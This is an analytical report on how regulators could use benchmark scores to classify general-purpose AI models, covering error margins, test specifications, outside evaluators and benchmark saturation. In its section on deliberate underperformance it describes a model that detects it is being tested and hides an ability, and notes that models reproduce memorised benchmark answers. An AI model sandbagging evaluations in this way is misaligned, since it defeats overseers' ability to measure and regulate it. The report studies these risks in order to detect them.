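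The formula works for a single task, but not for an average over different tasks. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. From the one-attempt rate, the formula would predict 96 per cent within four. This is far too high because Sol solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so extra attempts at the latter add little. Testers should apply the formula to each task separately or, better, run the extra attempts.

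Ten attempts also leave p itself very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent interval for a success rate (the Wilson interval) includes every value of p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. The chance of at least one success in five attempts could therefore be from about 44 to 99 per cent. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points on either side of 30 per cent would take around 80 attempts.

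AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result, about 31 to 83 per cent, overlaps heavily with the first one. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had solved before, which is separate evidence of improvement. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can significantly change its estimates, so evaluators should report the version as well as the model's name.

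### Scores close to the threshold

Question-and-answer benchmarks have many more items than an attack simulation, but often too few to separate similar models. GPQA-diamond, the science test in Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, has 198 questions. GPT-4o got 43.9 per cent of them right. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in that figure, is

√(0.439 × 0.561 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. The formula multiplies GPQA-diamond scores by 3.27, so this one benchmark adds a typical error of about 0.12 to the combined score. Mistral Large misses the illustrative threshold, GPT-4o's 0.99, by only 0.05, which is less than half the typical error from GPQA-diamond alone.

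Averaging three runs, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, reduces the variation from a model answering the same question differently each time, but not the variation from the choice of questions. A different set of 198 questions, equally hard on average, might suit one of the models better.

Comparing models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, because much of the luck in which questions were chosen affects both models. GPT-4o and Mistral Large answered the same 198 questions and got about 87 and 83 right, a gap of 2 percentage points. If they had taken separate tests of that length, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 5 points. Suppose they disagreed on 40 questions, with GPT-4o alone right on 22 and Mistral Large alone right on 18. The other 158 questions don't affect the gap, and the standard error falls to about √40 ÷ 198, or 3.2 points.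 That is still larger than the gap, and a split of 22 to 18 is no more surprising than 22 heads in 40 coin tosses.

A regulator using this method has to keep the reference model's answers to individual questions, not just its total score. Otherwise, any luck in GPT-4o's own test result stays in the 0.99 threshold for as long as the regulator uses it.

These calculations cover only random error. A fault in the test can move a score by much more than its standard error, as the token limit did with DeepSeek-R1. Jo and Wilson identify a less obvious problem. A benchmark usually has only one wording of each question, and the same people or software write all the questions. If a model performs worse on questions written in their style, it loses points throughout the test, and the standard error doesn't reflect this.

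To include this uncertainty, they use several wordings of each question and a method called a clustered bootstrap. The method draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original. Each question comes with the results for all its wordings. The method then calculates the score, repeats the process many times and takes the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the scores. The result depends on how well the invented wordings match what real users write, which nobody can know exactly.

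Time horizons have wide intervals too. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A four-hour threshold would be above the estimate but well within the interval.

### Comparing a model with people

A regulator may prefer a threshold such as "as good as a person", which is easier to explain than 0.99 on a statistical scale, but it then has to choose which people to compare the model with. A model could easily beat the public on a chemistry test and still lose to every chemist. Burden and colleagues suggest that people with advanced education may be the right comparison for complex scientific reasoning, and a broad sample of the population for general language comprehension. They recommend screening participants for education or technical skill, recording their backgrounds and giving everyone the same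 instructions.

Time horizons also depend on which people are timed on the tasks. If METR's testers had taken twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double without any model getting better.

The median, the result of the person in the middle, is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme results, but neither shows how much people differ. Burden and colleagues imagine two benchmarks on which the average person scores 50 per cent. Everyone scores 50 on the first, while scores on the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A model with 75 per cent of the average human score gets 37.5 on both, which is worse than everyone on the first benchmark but better than more than a third of people on the second.

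ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels in ARC-AGI-3. Suppose five people need 40, 60, 100, 110 and 300 actions to finish a level. A model that needs 90 beats the median of 100, although two of the five people did better. To claim that a model matches the best people, a tester would need to report where it falls in the whole range of human results. Five people are also too few to estimate the median precisely, so the human figure needs an uncertainty interval as well.

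### Deciding inside the margin of error

Burden and colleagues warn that small changes near a threshold are hard to handle and that providers might exploit them. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing a rule for uncertain results before anyone takes the test:

1. If the whole 95 per cent interval is above the threshold, the model is covered.
2. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the model is not covered.
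3. If the interval includes the threshold, the testers run a number of extra questions or attempts that the regulator has set in advance.
4. If the result is still uncertain, the regulator compares the costs of the two possible mistakes.

If an assessment wrongly classifies a model as highly capable, its provider has to pay for safety tests, security and reports, and useful products may be delayed. This mistake is usually reversible because the provider can ask for another assessment. If the assessment misses a highly capable model, the model may reach the public without those precautions. A later decision can't undo the harm if the model helps someone carry out a serious attack or its weights become freely available.

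Let F be the cost of wrongly covering a model, M the cost of wrongly missing one, and P the probability that the model's true level is above the threshold. Covering the model has the lower expected cost when

P > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a model above the threshold is as harmful as covering one below it, the regulator should cover a model when it is more likely than not to be above the threshold. If missing one is nine times as harmful, the regulator should cover a model whenever the probability is more than 10 per cent.

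With a threshold of 0.99, a typical error of 0.12 and no other evidence, Mistral Large's score of 0.94 gives it about a 34 per cent chance of truly being above the threshold. GPT-4o-mini, at 0.80, has about a 5 per cent chance. If missing a capable model is as bad as covering one that falls short, neither model is covered. If missing one is nine times as bad, only Mistral Large is covered. Nobody can calculate that ratio exactly, but any rule for close results implies one. A regulator that goes only by whether the score is above the threshold treats the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

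The number of runs has to be fixed in advance because a provider could otherwise repeat the test until it got the result it wanted. A model whose true level is exactly at the threshold has about an even chance of scoring below it in any one run. If its provider could run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the chance of submitting a score below the threshold would rise to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent.

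For dangerous abilities, another reason to count doubt against the provider is that it encourages more testing. A rule might cover any model able to complete a simulated attack in at least 20 per cent of attempts. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts has an interval of about 2 to 40 per cent. If doubt counts against the provider, the rule covers this model, and the provider has a reason to run another 90 attempts. Ten successes in 100 would give an interval of about 6 to 17 per cent, which is entirely below the threshold, so the rule would no longer apply. If doubt favoured the provider, it would have no reason to test further, because the model would already be outside the rule and more results could only hurt its case.

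## Writing the test conditions into a rule and deciding who runs the test

Before the test, a regulator should publish its rule for uncertain results, the threshold, the prompt, the token limit and every other condition that can change a score. Otherwise, whoever sets these afterwards can pick the ones that produce the result they want. Scientists in other fields deal with this problem through pre-registration, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. Carro et al. (2026) apply the idea to AI evaluations.

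Four documents from 2025 and 2026 show what such a plan might contain. They differ on how much to fix in advance, mainly because they serve different purposes.

### Four templates

Burden and colleagues wrote their testing conditions for the EU's entry test. They want the prompt format, settings and tools to be fixed, the model to work without human help during the test, and the scripts, code and questions to be public. They also want testers to prevent deliberate underperformance, for example by giving the test in a controlled environment with restricted access. A regulator can't both publish a set of questions and restrict access to it, so it would need a public set that lets providers check the method and a hidden set to see whether the public result holds.

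The EU's testing rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Providers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The chapter applies only to models already in the stricter class, so it doesn't help the Commission decide which models belong there.

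Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the skill of the attackers in the risk scenario and the tools and software that the model's users are likely to have. The appendix sets no token limit or number of runs, but it gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires a budget for finding software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower a score. A team with that budget would probably have noticed that DeepSeek-R1 was running out of tokens.

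The Code also requires providers to write down their thresholds. For each of the four main risks, a provider must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin in case the tests missed something. It must settle these tiers within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Since notification can come before training starts, the tiers may well exist before the first test. The provider can change them later, but it must record the change in a log and send the new version to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

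The American template, AI 800-2, is still a draft. It offers voluntary practices for technical staff who test AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. Guidance that an international group of government testing bodies published in July still links to the draft.

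In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University object that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. A single run can't distinguish a model that always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks from one that has a 70 per cent chance of solving each, because both can score 70 per cent. Over five runs, the first model solves the same 70 tasks every time, while the second solves only about 17 tasks every time but nearly all 100 at least once.

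Another response, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asked NIST to address evaluations for certification, because regulators and insurers increasingly rely on the results.

The July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The network wrote it for outside evaluators. The guidance distinguishes scoring answers, which should always be done the same way for every model, from obtaining them, which depends on the purpose of the test. That distinction explains most of the disagreement between Burden and colleagues, who fix the prompt to compare models, and the Code, which requires testers to adapt the conditions until they bring out what a model can do.

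| Clause | Burden and colleagues | Code of Practice | NIST draft | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether a model is general-purpose | Manage the risks of models in the stricter class | Improve automated testing | Help outside evaluators |
| Prompt and settings | Fixed in advance | Adapted to bring out full ability | Documented | Fixed or adapted, depending on the purpose |
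| Number of runs | No number | No number, but enough computing power for repeats | Balance cost and uncertainty | Balance precision and budget |
| Records | Public code and questions | Methods, all relevant results and at least five random samples per evaluation, for the AI Office | Details and data, ideally with transcripts | A log of each change to the protocol |

### A specimen specification

Plover is an imaginary model that takes in text and images and answers in text. A regulator wants to know whether it is highly capable with images. The specification could look like this:

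| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is highly capable at university-level questions that need a picture |
| Threshold | A score of at least 70 and a gain from the images of at least 40 per cent, published on 1 October 2026 |
| Model version | The version of 15 September 2026, without safety filters |
| Benchmark | PictureExam 2.1: 800 public and 200 hidden questions of equal difficulty, with ten answer options each |
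| Modalities | Images and typed text in, text out; no claim about speech or video |
| No-image baseline | All questions without images, once without comment and once with an instruction to guess; the higher score counts |
| Prompt | The wording in the annex, which asks for step-by-step working; no solved examples; temperature 1 |
| Reasoning and token limit | The highest effort setting available to customers; 64,000 tokens per question; if more than 1 per cent of answers reach the limit, double it and repeat those questions |
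| Tools and harness | A Python interpreter and no internet; harness 3.0, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
| Runs | Three with images, averaged; no other runs count |
| Scoring | Software compares each answer with the key; people check 50 answers marked right and 50 marked wrong |
| Public and hidden questions | If the two scores differ by more than two standard errors, only the hidden questions count |
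| Margin of error | If the 95 per cent interval includes 70, the regulator adds 800 hidden questions; if it still includes 70, the model is covered when the chance that its true level is above 70 exceeds 10 per cent |
| Records | All prompts, answers and error logs go to the regulator |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the provider changes the weights |

Suppose Plover averages 74 with images and scores 41 and 46 in the two runs without them. The gain over the higher baseline is (74 − 46) ÷ (100 − 46), or 52 per cent, which is enough. With 1,000 questions, the 95 per cent interval for the score is about 71 to 77. Plover therefore seems to be above the threshold.

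But its average of 74 combines 76 on the public questions with 66 on the hidden ones. The standard error of that ten-point difference is about 3.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and some of the public questions may have been in Plover's training data. Under the specification, only the hidden questions now count. The interval for 66 on 200 questions is about 59 to 73, which includes 70, so the regulator adds 800 more hidden questions. If Plover scores 66 on all 1,000, the interval narrows to about 63 to 69, and the model isn't covered. Without a clause on hidden questions, the regulator could have defended using 74 and the provider using 66.

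These intervals use the simple formula from the discussion of scoring. NIST reports that a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, often measures the uncertainty more precisely. It illustrated the method with results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-diamond.

The row on human checking follows the International Network's advice that testers compare automated scoring with human judgement on a representative sample. For multiple-choice questions, this mainly catches answers the software can't read and mistakes in the answer key. For essays or agent tasks, people would have to check many more answers.

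### The provider, an outside evaluator or the regulator

The provider can run the test most cheaply because it knows the model, has the computers and usually runs well-known benchmarks anyway. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let providers test their own models, following exact instructions from the regulator, which could supply the test as finished code in Inspect, AISI's open testing software. This would remove many accidental differences between providers' tests, but providers would still have an interest in the result.

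Outside evaluators have less to gain from a particular verdict, but they depend on the provider for access to the model. The Code therefore requires providers to give them enough time and computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's private reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, because it could learn the hidden questions from them. The Code also bars providers from retaliating against evaluators who study a model after its release, and it normally limits any delay in publishing their findings to 30 business days.

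The duty to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. A provider doesn't need them if its model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a provider that preferred not to be tested might not search very hard.

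A regulator can keep questions secret and test without the provider's goodwill. AISI points out that state bodies can also use national security expertise and information that private testers don't have, which matters most for weapons and cyber-attacks. The main disadvantage is that the regulator has to find skilled staff and pay for the tests.

For most models, the provider could sensibly run the public questions, while an outside evaluator runs the hidden ones and repeats some of the public ones. If Plover's evaluator repeated 200 questions, and its results differed from the provider's on about 40 to 50 of them, the standard error of the difference would be a little over 3 points. The evaluator would almost certainly catch a provider that had understated the score by 14 points, but probably not one that had understated it by 4. The regulator could save its own tests for disputed results,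 scores close to the threshold and dangerous abilities.

### The Commission's powers and the provider's right to object

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they include requests for information, access to models and recalls. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Accounts date the first such requests to either 24 or 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely for an official letter, since the 24th was a Monday and the 29th a Saturday.

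Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself if the information it has received isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks from a model in the stricter class, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

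Neither situation is specifically about classification. If the Commission suspected that a provider had failed to notify it of a model above 10^25 FLOP, it could presumably test the model to check compliance with the duty to notify. It is less clear whether the Commission could test Heron, the invented model below that threshold. It might have to rely on public scores and its scientific panel to decide whether to designate Heron.

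A provider can contest classification when it notifies the Commission, but if the Commission finds its arguments insufficient, the model stays in the stricter class. If the Commission instead designates a model on its own initiative, Article 52 lets the provider ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, so rerunning the same benchmark probably wouldn't be enough. A newly discovered fault in the benchmark, or evidence that the frontier has moved well past the model, might be enough. The provider can also challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months.

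A published specification would help both sides in a court dispute. The provider could argue that the testers had departed from it, and the court could check that claim without judging how capable the model is.

### Deliberate underperformance

Companies usually want high scores, but a provider that hopes to avoid the stricter class has a reason to want a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that a developer can get a low score by training its model to do badly on the test, or by testing an unaltered model badly, for example by giving it poor tools.

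The developer would probably look for the easiest place to lose points. In the combined formula of Hobbhahn and colleagues, that is GPQA-diamond, which has the highest weight per point. Their tiered procedure makes it even easier, because GPT-4o would only have to lose nine points on MMLU-Pro to fail the first tier and end the assessment. A regulator could reduce the temptation by running all the remaining tests on a random selection of the models that fail the first tier.

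Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. They expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations. One sign would be a much lower score on the public questions than on hidden questions of the same difficulty, the reverse of Plover's pattern.

They also think reputation will discourage cheating, because customers take a low score as a sign of a poor model. That works only if customers and the regulator see the same score. A provider could advertise a score obtained with generous test settings and send the regulator one obtained with limited settings. The regulator should therefore ask for every score the provider has published for the same benchmark, with an explanation of any difference.

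Hobbhahn and colleagues' main remedy for deliberately poor testing is to give the authority's result precedence if the authority gets substantially better performance with the methods the provider claimed to have used. They consider such cheating unlikely on question-and-answer tests because they specify the procedure for these tests in detail. But their own run of DeepSeek-R1 accidentally failed on those tests, and a dishonest provider could cause the same failure on purpose.

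The precedence rule has two gaps. It doesn't define "substantially", which a regulator could fix by requiring a difference larger than the margin of error. It also applies only when both sides use the same methods. Suppose a provider truthfully reported GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness, and the authority got a much higher score with the Provider Adapter. The rule wouldn't apply because the methods differed. For a dangerous ability, the authority's higher score should count whenever its setup stays within the published budget and list of tools. For a comparison between models, that would be unfair to whichever model the authority had studied hardest, so the score under the fixed conditions should count instead.

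A model might also underperform without its developer's involvement, if it detects that it is being tested and has learned to hide an ability. The Code requires providers to minimise this risk too. It lists fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, as one elicitation method. If fine-tuning on a few examples raises a model's score by far more than those examples could have taught it, the model probably had the ability already.

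### Whether a model can be tested apart from its use

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) questions the whole exercise, arguing that tests of a model apart from its use mislead regulators. A hospital may use Plover to sort X-rays overnight, while a museum uses it to label photographs. The hospital can't tell from Plover's score of 66 how often the model will miss a fracture, because that also depends on the hospital's X-ray machines and patients and on whether a radiologist checks the results.

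Much official guidance accepts this point. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which introduced another draft in August, notes that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between fields and that many parts of an evaluation are specific to one application. The Princeton researchers write that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to work alone. Even Burden and colleagues, who propose a test of models, write that a language model without a user interface is an "inert matrix", because nobody can give it instructions.

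The objection is convincing if a regulator takes a capability score as evidence that a model is safe or useful in a particular job, but weaker if the score only decides which providers must investigate further. Nobody can test a general-purpose model in every use before release, and many uses don't exist yet. The Code regulates models, but it tells providers to consider the software and computing resources that people are likely to use with them. A hazard-based threshold needs at least that much context because it is set with a particular kind of attacker in mind.

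### Gaming, cost and ageing

Publishing the test conditions lets a provider train for the prompt and question format even if it never sees the questions. Researchers did this with a video benchmark by generating new questions from its templates. But secret conditions would be worse for a legal rule, because providers couldn't tell whether the law covered them or show that a tester had made a mistake.

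Regulators can publish the test method while keeping the questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with large models that handle images and text. Secret questions put a provider at a disadvantage when it disputes a result, because it can't check them. The regulator could let an independent expert inspect the questions in confidence, and publish them once it has stopped using them.

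Running a benchmark costs little for the companies the stricter class was meant to cover. Plover's specification requires three runs with images and two without, a total of 5,000 answers. At 10,000 tokens per answer and GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, the answers cost $2,500, excluding staff. This is more than the roughly $1,000 that Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow, but less than 0.05 per cent of the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^25 operations.

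Outside evaluations cost much more, because specialists may need a month for each risk. The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to send less detailed reports and to ask the AI Office for help finding and using evaluators. Its drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations, according to a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If tens of models cross the compute threshold, as experts expected in April 2026, some will probably come from companies the drafters didn't have in mind. A regulator could then use a cheap benchmark to release those companies from the class, saving them far more than the test costs.

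Detailed rules also go out of date. A limit of 64,000 tokens may be generous today and far too low for next year's models. The Code avoids this problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without naming them, but a provider can't know before the test whether the AI Office will consider its methods good enough. For classification, it is better to put the duty to take the test in the law and the numbers in an annex that the regulator can replace quickly. The regulator also needs a default in case the replacement is late. Plover's specification expires on 31 March 2027, and unless the old conditions continue to apply for a few months, models released in April might not be tested.

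## Revising the threshold when benchmarks stop separating models

A six-month expiry date like the one in Plover's specification is realistic. Stanford HAI (2026) reports in its AI Index that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, meaning the best models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. A benchmark can also become unusable because some of its questions or answers are wrong, or because models saw the answers in training.

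### How each fault appears in the scores

Saturation makes the leading scores bunch together. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which covers a science test of 198 questions, had 26 models at 90 per cent or above on 1 September 2026. The top three scored 95.5, 95.2 and 94.7 per cent. With 198 questions, the typical random error at that level is about 1.5 points, about twice the gap between first and third. The order also depends on the tester. Vals AI puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, 95.2 to 94.4, while OpenAI reports Gemini ahead, 95.3 to 94.6.

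Faulty questions make scores level off below 100%, with strong models repeatedly failing the same ones. This can look like a limit on the models' ability until someone checks the questions.

Leaked answers make a model do better on old public questions than on new ones of similar difficulty. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that models might have learnt about the older flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the original and 39 per cent on the new version, while Sol scored 78.5 per cent and 5.5 per cent. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so leaks may not explain the whole drop.

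### SWE-bench Verified: wrong tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix a real bug in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, then keeping 500. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company then stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark.

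OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests were too narrow. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others. Another 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

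If no model could pass those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best model's score of 80.9 per cent, which seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement, would then be less than three points below the ceiling. OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description didn't explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced that setting. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

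OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed some of them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the leaks added to any model's score.

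OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. Seven months later, its results tables for Astra included neither benchmark.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: from 5 to 98 per cent

FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly secret. Tier 4, the hardest part, began with 50 research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI, gives the best score at the July 2025 launch as about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a record of 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of the next-best model. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent for Astra.

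The last score comes from a different version of the test. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of FrontierMath's problems and cautiously assumed an error rate of 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in May 2026. The corrected version appeared on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final error rate at 42 per cent. Across all four tiers, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

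In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 had errors. A model that solved every sound problem might have scored only about 62 per cent on the old version. Part of the rise from 38 to 97.6 per cent may therefore come from the corrections. To separate their effect from any improvement in the models, a tester would have to run GPT-5.4 Pro on the new version too.

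Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for Astra's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held out the other 20. After the removals, the new version has 41 private problems, so at least 13 of the held-out ones remain. A score of 97.6 per cent means that Astra missed one of the 41. It therefore solved all or all but one of the remaining held-out problems, and OpenAI did not have the solutions to those unless it has since gained access to more problems.

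QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. But Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent, Sol 83.0 and Claude Opus 5 73.2. Tier 4 can no longer measure progress beyond Astra, but a regulator could still use it to identify which models come close to Astra in maths.

### Applying the saturation rule to its own basket

Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed counting any of the six benchmarks in their basket as saturated if the three most capable models are all within one percentage point of its ceiling. The table shows the rule applied to every benchmark except MLE-bench, which wasn't part of their worked example.

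| Benchmark | Leading scores | Date | Saturated under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 92.4, 91.6, 91.5 | September 2026 | No |
| GPQA-diamond | 95.5, 95.2, 94.7 | September 2026 | No |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2 | Early 2025 | Not then |
| HumanEval | 97.0, 95.1, 93.9 | Early 2025 | Not then |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 | February 2026 | Not then |

The first two rows come from Vals AI. Notices on its GPQA and *MMLU Pro* pages say that it has stopped testing new models on these benchmarks because it considers them saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought HumanEval might no longer separate the leading models by May 2025.

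The literal rule is too strict. On GPQA-diamond, each of the three leading models could miss at most one of the 198 questions. On Tier 4, where one problem is worth 2.4 points, all three would need perfect scores.

Hobbhahn and colleagues allow the regulator to lower the ceiling if some of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, and they suspected that GPQA-diamond had some wrong answers. If nine of its 198 reference answers are wrong, a model that answered every sound question correctly and matched none of the wrong answers would score 95.5 per cent. All three leaders on Vals AI's list are within a point of that, so the benchmark would be saturated. With eight wrong answers, the ceiling would be 96.0, more than a point above the third model's 94.7, so a single disputed question could decide whether the benchmark counts as saturated.

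Astra's reported 96.0 per cent corresponds to 190 correct answers, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists a similar score of 96.3. If nine of the published answers were wrong, Astra must have matched at least one of them. It could have done so by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's writer, or by having memorised the published answer. Because of this last possibility, a score above the corrected ceiling is a reason to check for leaked answers.

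On SWE-bench Verified, even a corrected ceiling wouldn't have triggered the rule in February, because the top three models would have needed at least 82.6 per cent and the best scored 80.9. The rule doesn't cover leaks, so a regulator would need a separate ground for dropping the benchmark.

A better test of saturation would compare the gap between models with the margin of error near the threshold. It would show that the same benchmark can be good for one threshold and useless for another. In Vals AI's results, the first version of GPT-4o scored 50.3 per cent on GPQA-diamond. Models just above and below a fixed threshold at that level would have plenty of room to differ, but those near a threshold at Astra's level would have almost none.

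The basket's combined score also has little room left at the top. A perfect model would get 4.90 on the four-benchmark formula. Fable 5.1 would get 4.49, using Vals AI's results for two of the benchmarks and assuming full marks on the other two. That is 3.5 points above GPT-4o, the illustrative reference model, but later models could beat Fable 5.1 by at most 0.41 points.

### What a moving threshold does to an old model

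The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining many benchmarks and adding harder ones as they appear. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Suppose a regulator covers every model that scores within 14 points of the best, a gap of roughly a year. OpenAI's o1, which Hobbhahn and colleagues considered a realistic reference model in July 2025, scores 142.7.

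| Date | Best model | Its score | Threshold | o1's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 128.7 | 14.0 above |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 133.1 | 9.6 above |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 152 | 9.3 below |

In under two years, o1 falls from the top of the list to well outside the "highly capable" class, although it can still do everything it could do in 2024. If its provider had to guard the weights against theft because of a particular danger, the regulator should end that duty only after checking whether that danger remains.

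The threshold also needs to refer to a fixed edition of the scores. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page lists Astra at 166, while another Epoch AI page from the same month lists it at 167. The 90 per cent interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7. A threshold written to one decimal place would therefore suggest more precision than the index has.

Astra also scores higher than Fable 5.1 on the general index (166 to 164), although Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering (167 to 164).

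### Six-monthly updates and delegated acts

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds, models and test instructions every six months, with help from an expert group if needed. The group would remove saturated benchmarks and add new ones. The regulator would then set the threshold between the weakest model it counts among the most advanced and the strongest model it doesn't. Some models would stop being classed as "highly capable" at each update.

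At the current pace, the frontier rises about seven points on Epoch AI's index between threshold revisions. In mid-September 2026, Astra, Fable 5.1 and Sol were only four points apart. Even on this schedule, a threshold meant to catch models level with the frontier could therefore be noticeably out of date just before each revision.

EU law is slower, because the Commission must make such changes by delegated act under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act. According to Recital 111, the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The objection period alone can therefore last six months, as long as the whole cycle that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. If the preparation took another six months, the frontier would have moved about 14 points before the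 new threshold applied.

By 27 July 2026 the Commission had not used this power to change the figure of 10^25 operations, and it is unclear whether the figure should rise or fall. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations to reach would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later, so a threshold meant to mark a constant level of capability should fall. But tens of models may soon exceed the present figure, so a threshold meant to cover only the leading models should rise.

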